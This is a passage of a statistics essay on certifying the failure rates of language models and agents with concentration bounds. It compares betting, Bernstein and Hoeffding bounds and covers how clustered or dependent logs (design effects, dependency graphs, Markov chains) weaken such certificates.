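| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No failures | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.86% | 0.60% |
| 20 failures | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 500 failures | 53.9% | 53.9% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 0.2 | 13.9% | 12.5% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 on every run | 53.9% | 53.9% | 50.9% | 50.6% |

In the three pass-or-fail rows, the empirical Bernstein bound is wider than the relative entropy bound, so there is little reason to use it for such scores. It is tighter in the last two rows, where the scores vary less than pass-or-fail scores with the same mean. The fixed bet does better than empirical Bernstein in every row except the one with 500 failures, where a stake of 0.5 is far too large.

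The evaluator can avoid such mismatches by adjusting the stake as scores come in. Each bet remains fair as long as its stake depends only on earlier scores. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* uses a rule that sets the stake to the gap between m and the average score so far, divided by m(1 − m), and keeps the result between 0 and 0.5. If half of the runs so far have failed, the stake against m = 55% is 0.2. Since m(1 − m) is the variance of a pass-or-fail score, the stakes are smaller than steady fractional scores would justify. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe several strategies that also use the observed spread of the scores. In their example with scores clustered around 0.25, the resulting intervals were narrower than the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals.

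When the stakes change over time, the certificate depends on the order of the runs. A team that reshuffled its results until the certificate looked good would invalidate it. The evaluator must either fix the order before testing or average the final wealth over many random orders. If the scores are independent, this average still has an expectation of at most 1 at the true risk, so Markov's inequality applies to it.

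Ville's inequality covers the whole sequence of bets, so testers who use one fixed order may check the wealth after every run and stop whenever they like. *CELEUS* uses this property to evaluate language models on a fixed pool of questions. It divides the starting wealth between bets that the risk is higher than m and bets that it is lower, which gives a two-sided interval. It also lets the evaluator choose which questions to score next and uses estimates that are easier to obtain for those not yet scored. To keep the bets fair, it corrects for differences in the questions' chances of being picked.

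In its experiments, *CELEUS* reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer scored questions than other methods. Betting alone doesn't account for that saving, because the choice of questions and the use of estimates that take little compute also reduce the variance. Estimates from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters accounted for a reduction of 10% to 23% when the model under test was much larger.

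### A comparison on 716 configurations

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte compared Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and betting bounds on real model outputs. The study covers eight datasets and six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In three datasets, the model must find names of people, places and similar entities in text. Two contain factual questions, two are multiple-choice exams, and one requires information in JSON, a structured format. The extraction tasks give partial credit, and the others are pass or fail.

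The system computes a confidence score, such as how often ten sampled answers agree with the main one, and answers only if the score is above a threshold. The evaluator wants a threshold at which the risk among answered inputs is at most a target α, with δ = 0.1. Kotte used 60% of each dataset to find a threshold and the rest to check it. A configuration is a combination of model, dataset, confidence score and target, and it counts as certified if at least one threshold passes. There are 716 configurations, from 179 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score, each with four targets between 5% and 20%.

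Testing many thresholds on the same data would normally require a union bound. Kotte avoids it by starting with the strictest threshold, relaxing it step by step, and stopping at the first one that fails the test. The procedure can certify a threshold that is too risky only if the first such threshold in this order passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

| Configurations certified | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
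| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |
| Variance below 0.1 (88) | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Variance of 0.1 or more (628) | 4 | 7 | 8 |

None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the held-out data. Over five different splits, one did for each method, out of 261 certified with Hoeffding's bound, 361 with empirical Bernstein and 409 with betting. Where all three methods certified a configuration, the system also declined slightly fewer inputs with the tighter bounds, 6.9% with empirical Bernstein and 6.2% with betting, compared with 7.6% with Hoeffding's.

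Low-variance configurations accounted for 18 of the 21 certifications that empirical Bernstein added to Hoeffding's. The betting bound helped most when data were scarce. With only 10% of the data for finding a threshold, it certified 4.2% of configurations, compared with 1.9% for empirical Bernstein and 1.1% for Hoeffding's bound.

At looser targets the order changed, and Hoeffding's bound certified the most combinations. At a target of 30%, it certified 42 of the 179, empirical Bernstein 35 and betting 41. At 40%, they certified 57, 48 and 55. The tasks that become certifiable at these targets have failure rates of 20% or 30%. The variance there is close to its maximum, so empirical Bernstein gains little from estimating it, while its bound still includes the additive term. Kotte calculates the lowest target at which the order can change for a given number of answered inputs. This target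 is never below 16.9% for samples of at least 35, and it is about 25% for 1,000.

The comparison makes Hoeffding's bound look weaker than it is, because Kotte used the two-sided ln(2/δ), which at δ = 0.1 makes the radius 14% wider than an upper limit requires. Empirical Bernstein needs ln(2/δ) even for a one-sided limit, since half of δ goes to the variance. Hoeffding's bound has no variance to estimate, so sharing the constant does not make the two formulas directly comparable, as Kotte argues it does. Some of the 21 additional certifications may therefore come from the constant. Kotte used the same constant at the looser targets, where Hoeffding's lead would otherwise have been larger. The comparison also puts betting at a disadvantage, because Kotte computed the final wealth for 22 orders of the data and used the lowest.

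The JSON dataset shows how much the constant can matter. Averaged over five of the models, the risk was 3.3% and the variance 0.007. With 360 inputs for calibration and no abstentions, the limit would be 9.8% from Hoeffding's bound as Kotte used it, 9.0% from the one-sided version and 6.3% from empirical Bernstein. The relative-entropy bound ignores the low variance but would still give a lower limit, 5.7%, because at this sample size the additive term alone adds 1.9 points to the empirical Bernstein limit. The reversal at loose targets is therefore mainly a reason to avoid empirical Bernstein in small samples, not a reason to prefer Hoeffding's bound. Kotte makes a similar point about the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which is never looser than Hoeffding's.

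### When the risk is above the target

The choice of bound made little difference for the 628 high-variance configurations, mainly because the models failed too often. Their average risk was 46% on the entity tasks, 62% on factual questions and 42% on the exams, while the targets were 20% or less. If the true risk exceeds the target, a valid method should certify the model in at most a fraction δ of samples, however tight its bound.

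The system can still meet the target by declining to answer, but Kotte shows that there is a minimum share of inputs it must decline. Call the overall risk μ and the share of answered inputs p. The answered inputs can contribute at most αp to the overall risk, and the others at most 1 − p, since no score exceeds 1. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which means that

share declined ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

For factual questions at a target of 10%, the minimum is 57.8%. For the coding agent with a true risk of 2% and a target of 1%, it is only about 1% of tasks. Reaching this minimum would require a confidence score that identifies the failures perfectly, and the scores in the study were far from perfect. The best general-purpose score ranked a wrong answer below a right one 60% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. Combining several scores certified no configurations beyond those that individual scores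 had already certified.

A better model helped more. On one of the entity datasets, the smallest model had a risk of 42% and the largest had a risk of 24%. With the largest model, the betting bound certified a target of 25%, and with a target of 30% the system could answer every input.

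## What dependence between logged interactions does to the guarantee

Every certificate so far assumes independent runs, which the company with the coding agent can get by sampling tasks at random. But the company already has a log of real customer work, which costs almost nothing to use. Suppose the log holds 1,000 interactions, 20 from each of 50 customers. Even if the customers are a random sample, interactions from the same customer are not independent, so the log may contain much less information about the agent than 1,000 independent runs would.

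### Where the dependence comes from

Within a session, a model sees its own earlier answers, and a mistake there can lead to more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that maps words to numbers and had them keep a running sum as new words arrived. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the history, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. Even for those models, turns in a session can still be dependent because they share one user and often one task.

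Users also come back. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about 1.04 million ChatGPT conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, or about five per address. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 of these users over about 140,000 sessions. Most users settled on their ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions, and the text patterns they used early on recurred 5 to 50 times more often. This result is about wording, so it doesn't show how strongly one user's failure scores are correlated, but a habitual phrasing that confuses the agent will probably do so repeatedly.

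Grouping a log by user misses some of the dependence, because different users may paste the same text. In the WildChat logs, 211 users sent one jailbreak prompt a total of 3,903 times. Toxicity classifiers flagged 62% of the responses to it, compared with 6.6% of all chatbot turns. Test builders create similar dependence when they write many variants of one template or take many tasks from one code repository. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to any of them as a single cluster. In one of its measurements, counting the answers separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

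Repeated attempts at one prompt share its difficulty, so their results are correlated when used as evidence about new prompts. In red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful behavior, attempts can also build on each other. If an expert sends a hundred probes and adapts each one to the previous response, Kaur counts the whole sequence as one trial.

### The design effect

Suppose the n scores come in clusters of V, such as 20 interactions per customer. Each score has variance σ², two scores from the same cluster have correlation ρ, and scores from different clusters are independent. The variance of the sum of all n scores is the sum of their variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. The variances contribute nσ². Each score has V − 1 partners in its cluster, so n(V − 1) ordered pairs contribute ρσ² each, and all other pairs contribute nothing. Dividing by n² gives

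variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (V − 1)ρ).

If the scores were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/n, so the bracket is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. The survey statistician Leslie Kish named this factor the design effect in 1965. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would give an equally precise average.

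The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance due to differences between clusters. An agent that fails 20% of the time for one customer in ten and never for the others has a 2% risk. The customers' failure rates have a variance of 0.1 × 0.2² − 0.02², or 0.0036, and a single score has a variance of 0.0196, so ρ is 0.18. With 20 interactions per customer, the design effect is 4.5, and the company's 1,000 interactions estimate the risk about as precisely as 220 independent ones would.

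More data from the same customer soon adds little. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives an upper limit of 1/ρ on the effective sample size of a single cluster. At ρ = 0.1, nine interactions from one customer count as five independent ones, 81 count as nine, and no number of them counts as more than ten.

Real clusters differ in size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) follows Kish in suggesting the average cluster size as a reasonable approximation for V. This can badly underestimate the design effect when a few users are very active. If 900 customers have one interaction each and one customer has 100, the average size is 1.1, which gives a design effect of 1.02 at ρ = 0.2. Repeating the derivation above for unequal clusters replaces V with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, which is 10.9 here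 and gives a design effect of 3.0.

Published values of ρ run from almost 0 to almost 1. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited Gemini models for sycophancy by putting the same 350 prompts to eight variants under three conditions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance with many questions per underlying rule, and *GYROval* (2026) tests cultural values with 225 short scenarios, each run many times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same answer ten times. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) looked at the difference between two models' scores within each subject of the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro.

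| What shares a cluster | Cluster size | ρ | Design effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions in one MMLU-Pro subject (score differences, median) | 859 | 0.001 | 1.9 |
| Responses to one sycophancy prompt | 25 | 0.17 | 5.2 |
| Verdicts on one answer by the same judge | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 5.5–9.4 |
| Runs of one scenario in *GYROval* | 30 | close to 1 | about 30 |
| Questions from one maintenance rule | 45 | 0.90 | about 40 |
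| Attempts at one easy GAIA question by GPT-5 with search | 64 | 0.77 | 50 |

The top row shows that a correlation of 0.001 can nearly double the variance if the clusters are large enough. For one pair of models in the same study, the design effect was 31.5. The whole question set in *DiagnosticIQ* provides about as much information as 130 independent questions. When each rule counts as one observation, none of the four closest comparisons between leading models is statistically significant. *The Granularity Gap* reports that its confidence intervals, which treat 8,830 responses as independent, are about 2.3 times too narrow.

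Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a high ρ as a sign of a reliable agent, because the agent then gives consistent results on the same task. For a certificate, however, a high ρ means that repeated attempts add almost no evidence about new questions. GPT-5's 3,392 attempts at the 53 easiest questions provide about as much of this evidence as 68 independent runs. One of the paper's formulas for the standard error divides by the total number of attempts, so its result would be about seven times too small for predicting performance on new questions. Another formula in the paper separates the two sources of variance correctly and leads to the sound advice to use new tasks before repeating old ones. If differences between tasks cause five times as much variance as repetition, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks forty times each, though both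 use 400 runs.

Readers of safety reports usually can't calculate a design effect. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found that none reported the dependence between its trials.

### Duplicated data

The design effect describes the variance, but Hoeffding's guarantee concerns a probability. Exact copies show what happens to that probability. Suppose a logging error writes every score V times, so a log of n entries holds only n/V distinct scores. The copies don't change the average. The evaluator, unaware of the error, uses the radius for n independent scores, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Hoeffding's theorem, applied to the n/V scores that really are independent, limits the probability of a certificate that is too low to

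e^(−2(n/V) × ln(1/δ)/(2n)) = e^(−ln(1/δ)/V) = δ^(1/V).

If each independent interaction appears V times in the log and the evaluator counts every copy as a separate sample, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the certificate fails by δ^(1/V) instead of δ. At δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.22 for V = 2 and 0.55 for V = 5. The evaluator claims 95% coverage, but with five copies of each interaction the theorem guarantees only 45%.

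The same limit holds for any dependence within clusters of size V, as long as the clusters are independent of each other. The theorem applies to the n/V cluster averages because they are independent and each lies between 0 and 1. When the scores within each cluster are exact copies, the averages vary as much as single scores do, so the theorem can't give a tighter limit without further information.

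Duplicate scores weaken the guarantee by a larger factor when the error allowance δ is stricter. If an evaluator sets δ to 0.001 without knowing that every score appears twice, the guarantee only limits the probability of error to 0.032, which is 32 times the allowance. At δ = 0.05, the same duplication makes the limit 4.5 times the allowance.

The certificate's actual error rate is lower than the theorem's limit because Hoeffding's bound is loose. For a log of 1,000 entries and δ = 0.05, the binomial distribution gives the following probabilities that the certificate is below the true risk.

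| Copies of each score | Limit from the theorem | True risk 50% | True risk 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 22% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 55% | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 74% | 24% | 12% |

With two copies of each interaction, the guarantee already drops to 78%, but the certificate still covers a true risk of 50% in 96% of logs. An evaluator who checked coverage in a simulation might conclude that duplication is harmless.

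### Why mild dependence often does no visible harm

For a large number of clusters, the average is again approximately normal, now with a standard deviation of σ√(D/n), where D is the design effect. The unadjusted Hoeffding certificate keeps its promised coverage as long as its radius is at least z of these standard deviations, with z = 1.645 at δ = 0.05. Setting the two equal and solving for D gives the break-even design effect:

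D = ln(1/δ)/(2z²σ²).

This is the square of the ratio of Hoeffding's radius to the normal one. At δ = 0.05 it is 0.554/σ², so when the scores vary less, there can be more dependence before Hoeffding's radius becomes too narrow. The table also gives the ρ at which clusters of 10 and 100 interactions reach that point.

| True failure rate | Break-even design effect | ρ for clusters of 10 | ρ for clusters of 100 |
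| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.13 | 0.012 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 0.18 | 0.017 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 0.57 | 0.052 |

This slack is why people can call the bound conservative under mild dependence and see nothing go wrong. But dependence reduces the slack. At a failure rate of 50%, coverage falls from 99.3% with independent scores to 96% at a design effect of 2, 92% at 3 and 86% at 5. Whether a given ρ counts as mild depends on cluster size. At the same failure rate, a ρ of 0.05 is harmless with ten interactions per customer but not with a hundred.

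The break-even calculation is not a guarantee, because it relies on σ, which depends on the unknown risk, and on a normal approximation that is poor when there are few clusters. At the break-even point, Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's that uses only the variance, shows only that the certificate is wrong with probability at most 27%. A smaller δ also leaves less room for dependence. At δ = 0.001, the break-even design effect for a failure rate of 50% is 1.4.

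The company may also be unable to detect the dependence from the log. Suppose the agent always fails for one customer in ten and never fails for the rest, and the log contains 100 interactions from each of ten customers. The true risk is 10%. In 35% of such logs, the agent fails for none of the ten customers, so the certificate is 3.9%. Every score is then the same, and the company has no way to estimate ρ.

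Dependence between logged interactions affects tighter bounds more than Hoeffding's because they have less slack. If the true risk is 10% and the log holds five copies of each of 200 scores, Hoeffding's bound, calculated as if there were 1,000 independent runs, is below the true risk in about 3% of logs. The exact binomial limit, calculated the same way, is below it in about 21%. An evaluator who replaces Hoeffding's bound with a tighter one therefore needs to be more careful about independence.

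### Measurements on templates, repositories and passages

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by fixing the number of problems and varying the number of sources they came from. The study used GSM-Symbolic, a school mathematics benchmark with many variants of each problem template. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted every problem 64 times. For each design, Qiu then drew 1,000 random tests of 100 problems and scored each problem by its average over 16 attempts. The mix of difficulty levels was always the same.

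Qiu tested ordinary two-sided 95% intervals based on the normal distribution, not Hoeffding's bound. We can estimate the coverage of a one-sided Hoeffding certificate from the measured standard deviations, again with a normal approximation. For 100 problems, the certificate's radius is 12.2 points.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Coverage of the normal interval (Qiu) | Coverage of the Hoeffding certificate (estimated) |
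| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 97% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 91% |

Differences between templates account for about three quarters of the variance in how often the model solves a problem, so another variant of the same template adds little information. With 20 templates, going from five variants each to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%. The normal interval is between 13.4 and 13.8 points wide in every row, because its width depends on the spread of the 100 scores and not on which templates the problems came from.

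The two coverage columns aren't directly comparable, since the normal interval can miss on either side. A one-sided normal limit would cover about 80% at 20 × 5 and 73% at 10 × 10, by the same estimate. Hoeffding's certificate covers more often only because it is so wide. The scores here have a variance of about 0.12, so the break-even design effect is a little below 5. With Qiu's pilot estimate of ρ = 0.74, the design effect is 4.0 at 20 × 5 and 7.7 at 10 × 10, so the certificate holds at 20 × 5 but fails at 10 × 10.

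Clustering was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories. In the public results of 129 submitted systems, Qiu found a median ρ of 0.034. It fell to 0.012 after an adjustment for task difficulty, so much of the similarity within a repository comes from its tasks being similar in difficulty. Scores on a 40-task test had a standard deviation of 7.1 points when Qiu drew the tasks at random and 9.0 points when they came from two repositories, which made the two-repository test about as precise as one with 26 random tasks. The normal interval's coverage fell from 95% for random tasks to 83% when all 40 came from one repository.

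The Hoeffding radius for 40 tasks is 19.4 points, more than twice the larger of these standard deviations, so a certificate from two repositories would still have about 98% coverage. Choosing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average solve rate by 3 to 4 points compared with the full benchmark. This error overstates the failure rate, which is safe for a failure certificate, but a different set of repositories might understate it.

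Miller had found the problem on other benchmarks in 2024, using models from Anthropic. Miller's clustered standard errors don't require a value of ρ. To compute them, Miller starts with the usual variance and adds the product of the two questions' deviations from the average for every pair of questions in the same cluster. On the reading tests DROP and RACE-H, a cluster is the set of questions about one passage. On MGSM, it is one mathematics problem in ten languages. The last column estimates the coverage of a one-sided Hoeffding certificate by comparing its radius with Miller's clustered standard error.

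| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Design effect | Hoeffding coverage (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 82% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 93% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | over 99.9% |

On DROP, the Hoeffding radius for 9,622 questions is 1.25 points, while the clustered standard error is 1.34. A 95% certificate would therefore be too low almost one time in five, and adding more passages of the same kind would not reduce that failure rate.

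### When dependence makes the bound safer

Negative dependence makes Hoeffding's bound more conservative than it is for independent scores. If failures in some runs make failures in others less likely, the errors partly cancel and the design effect is below 1.

The most common case of negative dependence is sampling without replacement, for which Hoeffding proved that the bound holds. The design-effect formula shows how much the variance falls if we treat the whole log of N entries as one cluster. If the evaluator draws all N, the average has zero variance, so 1 + (N − 1)ρ = 0 and the correlation ρ between any two draws is −1/(N − 1). For a sample of n entries, the design effect is then 1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1), so drawing half of a large log gives about half the variance of the same number of independent draws.

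Hoeffding's radius does not account for the gain in precision from sampling without replacement. Bardenet and Maillard (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, call it "very conservative" when the sample is half of the population or more. Robert Serfling had already proved a tighter version in 1974, which multiplies the radius by √(1 − (n − 1)/N), almost exactly the square root of the design effect. Bardenet and Maillard improved it slightly for samples larger than half of the population. With Serfling's factor, the radius for a sample of 1,000 entries falls from 3.9 points to 3.7 if the log has 10,000 entries, 2.7 if it has 2,000 and 1.2 if it has 1,100.

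*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses Serfling's version in a monitoring system that audits a random sample from a window of recent data. The smaller radius applies only to the average over that window, not to future traffic.

Stratified sampling works in a similar way. The company could divide its tasks into types and draw a fixed number of each, in proportion to their share of the real workload. The draws are independent but have different expected scores, which Hoeffding's theorem allows, and the mix of types no longer varies from test to test. If half of the tasks fail 20% of the time and the other half never do, stratifying lowers the variance of the average score by 11%. The bound stays valid and becomes a little more conservative. But if the shares are wrong, the certificate applies to a different workload from the real one.

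Qiu measured the coverage of normal intervals on MATH-500, a set of competition problems divided into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. Coverage was 58% when each test consisted of all the problems from 12 groups, and 99% when every test had the same mix of groups. Qiu also found that on SWE-bench Verified, drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a standard deviation 4% lower than drawing 40 tasks at random. Only ten repositories had enough tasks to be eligible, so choosing eight of them was close to stratifying by repository.

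Hoeffding's proof uses independence in only one step, to replace the expectation of a product with the product of the expectations. The proof also works for other kinds of negative dependence if the expectation of the product is smaller than the product of the expectations. For pass-or-fail scores, *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (2018) shows that the bound on too many successes holds if, in every subset of the runs, the probability that all runs succeed is no larger than the product of their individual success probabilities. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) credits the main argument to Panconesi and Srinivasan and points out that each tail needs its own condition. The condition on successes is the relevant one here because a certificate is too low when there are unusually many successes. For fractional scores, *Novel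 Bernstein-like Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that the same bounds hold under a stronger property called negative association.

The guarantee can fail even when every pair of runs is independent. Ten fair coin flips can generate 1,023 scores, one for each way to choose one or more of the coins, where a score is a failure if the chosen coins show an odd number of heads. Each score has a 50% chance of being a failure, and any two scores are independent, so the design effect is exactly 1. But there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten coins land tails, which makes all 1,023 scores successes. At δ = 0.0001, the certified upper bound is then 6.7%, although the true risk is 50%. This happens about ten times as often as δ allows.

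## Corrected bounds for dependent logs and what they cost

To certify an agent from a dependent log, an evaluator has to replace independence with some other assumption. The easiest one to defend is usually that users are independent, even if each user's own interactions are not. Suppose the company with the coding agent collects 2,000 interactions, ten from each of 200 users. The assumption allows a user's habits to affect all ten of their interactions, but an outage or a model update that affected everyone at once would still break it.

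### Independent clusters

Hoeffding's theorem needs independent quantities with known ranges, and the users' total scores meet both conditions. If user c has n_c interactions, that user's total lies between 0 and n_c. The version of the theorem for unequal ranges then gives

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) × Σn_c²/(2n²)),

where the sum runs over all users. When m users have equally many interactions, the radius simplifies to √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). For the 200 users at δ = 0.05 it is 8.7 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for 2,000 independent interactions.

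An evaluator who kept one interaction per user and threw away the other 1,800 would get the same 8.7 points. The extra interactions make R̂ steadier, but they don't shorten the radius. This is because Hoeffding's lemma allows each user's average to vary as much as a coin flip, which can happen only if all of a user's interactions succeed or fail together. The correction therefore multiplies the squared radius by the cluster size V, as if ρ were 1. The variance of R̂ grows only by the design effect, 1 + (V − 1)ρ. The radius is too wide by a factor of

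√(V/(1 + (V − 1)ρ)),

and this comes on top of the slack that Hoeffding's bound has for independent scores.

| Correlation within a cluster (ρ) | Excess width, clusters of 10 | Excess width, clusters of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

So the correction wastes the most when dependence is mild, which is also when an evaluator is most tempted to skip it.

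Very active users widen the radius further. If 900 users have one interaction each and one user has 100, the radius is 12.8 points, even with 901 independent users. Averaging the scores within each user first, and then across users, cuts the radius to 4.1 points. But that certificate bounds the failure rate for a randomly chosen user, not for a randomly chosen interaction, and the two rates differ if heavy users bring harder tasks.

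### Dependency graphs

Some logs don't split into separate clusters. Suppose each of the 200 users picks ten prompts from a library of 200 templates, and each template gets used ten times. Two interactions may be dependent because they share a user or a template. If the shared templates connect all the users, directly or through other users, the whole log is one cluster and the cluster radius is over 100 points.

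*Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables* (Janson, 2002) extends Hoeffding's bound to such cases. Each interaction is represented by a point, and a line joins any two that may be dependent. Each interaction must be independent of all the interactions it has no line to, taken together. Pairwise independence is not enough, as the example with ten coins showed. The points are then colored so that no line joins two of the same color, which makes all interactions of one color independent of each other.

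Suppose k colors are enough and each covers n/k interactions. R̂ is then the average of k color averages. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. The limit that Hoeffding's proof gives for n/k independent scores therefore also holds for R̂, and the radius is

√(k × ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This argument does not require the colors to be independent of each other. Hoeffding used the same method in 1963 for a special class of sums.

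Janson's theorem replaces k with the fractional chromatic number, which can be smaller. *Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces* (Paulin, 2012) defines this as the smallest number q for which a set of mutually unconnected points can be drawn at random so that every point has at least a 1/q chance of selection. For example, five interactions in a ring, each connected to its two neighbors, need three colors. But there are five pairs of non-neighbors, and choosing one of these pairs at random selects each interaction with probability 2/5, so the fractional chromatic number is 2.5.

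The number can be hard to calculate for a large log. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, suggest substituting the largest number of lines at any point, plus one. In the log with templates, each interaction has lines to nine others from the same user and nine with the same template, so the substitute is 19 and the radius is 11.9 points. A theorem about graphs by Dénes Kőnig shows that ten colors are enough here, which reduces the radius to 8.7 points, the same as when accounting for users alone.

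In ordinary clusters, each of a user's interactions needs a different color, so the largest cluster sets the number of colors. Janson's bound therefore equals the cluster bound when all clusters are the same size and is looser when they are not. With 900 users who have one interaction each and one user who has 100, Janson's radius is 38.7 points, compared with 12.8 for the cluster bound. Janson remarks that an intermediate step of the proof can be much tighter than the theorem. With the simplest coloring, that step gives a radius of 15.8 points in this example.

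A line in the graph means only that two interactions may be dependent, so a correlation of 0.001 costs as much as an exact copy. Janson acknowledges that the method is likely to be wasteful when the dependence is weak. Lampert, Ralaivola and Zimin (2018), in *Dependency-dependent Bounds for Sums of Dependent Random Variables*, proved a bound that ignores all lines weaker than a threshold γ. They measure strength by the largest gap between the probability that two events both happen and the product of their separate probabilities. For a deviation of t, their limit on the error probability is

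e^(−nt²/(8k)) + 18nγ√(2/t),

where k now counts the colors for the remaining lines.

Even weak correlations between a user's interactions are far too strong for this bound. With 2,000 interactions and t = 0.1, the second term stays below 0.025 only if γ is less than about 1.6 in ten million. At a failure rate of 5% and ρ = 0.05, the probability that two interactions of one user both fail exceeds the product of their individual failure probabilities by 0.0024, about 15,000 times that threshold. The constant in the first term also makes the radius at least four times as wide as Janson's for the same number of colors, so ignoring weak lines gives a smaller radius than Janson's only if it cuts the number of colors more than sixteenfold.

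A better way to shorten the radius is to use the low failure rate. Pelekis, Ramon and Wang (2018), in *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds*, gave a new proof of Janson's theorem that uses the relative-entropy form of the bound. If 5% of the 200 users' interactions fail, that form gives a radius of 4.7 points instead of 8.7. The radius is smaller because this form doesn't assume that half of the users fail, though it still assumes perfect correlation within each user.

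### Markov chains

In a long-running process, such as an agent that works through a queue and keeps notes, each interaction may depend on all earlier ones, though less on those further back. Coloring doesn't help here, because every pair of interactions must be joined by a line. The usual model is a Markov chain, in which the past affects the next state only through the present one.

Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, multiply the squared radius by (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), which gives

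√((1 + λ)/(1 − λ) × ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly the influence of the chain's current state fades. If a quantity depends on the current state and has a long-run average of zero, its expected value one step later, as a function of the current state, has a standard deviation at most λ times that of the quantity itself. For independent draws, λ is 0 and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's.

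| λ | Factor on the squared radius | Radius for 1,000 interactions, δ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3.9 points |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 points |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6.7 points |
| 0.9 | 19 | 16.9 points |

Unlike the cluster and graph corrections, this one depends on how strong the dependence is. Suppose a process repeats its last score with probability λ and otherwise draws a new one. Scores k steps apart then have correlation λ^k, and over a long log the variance of R̂ is larger than it would be with independent scores by a factor of 1 + 2λ + 2λ² + 2λ³ + …, which equals (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). Fan and colleagues use this process to prove that no smaller factor would work for all chains with the same λ. For this process, the corrected bound has no excess width beyond the slack already in Hoeffding's bound.

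For other processes the factor can be much too large, because λ depends on the slowest-changing part of the state, even if that part hardly affects failures. Suppose the topic of the agent's work stays the same from one interaction to the next with probability 0.9, and topics account for only 2% of the variance in scores. Then λ is 0.9 and the factor is 19, but the true design effect is only about 1.4. The radius is about 3.7 times as wide as the dependence requires.

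Fan and colleagues also show that the radius needs no widening for a chain whose scores only tend to alternate, as long as the same rule scores every interaction. However, the radius can also depend on where the log starts. If the log begins in a state that the chain occupies a tenth of the time in the long run, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(10/δ), which widens the radius by a third at δ = 0.05.

The larger difficulty is that the evaluator doesn't know λ. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) proves limits on how accurately it can be estimated from one log. Even with only two states, the log has to be long enough to include the rarer one. If the chain may spend as little as 0.1% of its time in that state, then for any method of estimating 1 − λ from 250 observations, there is a chain on which the estimate is off by at least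 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. If λ is 0.625 and the evaluator uses 0.5, an error of 1/8, the correct radius is 20% wider than the one the evaluator computes.

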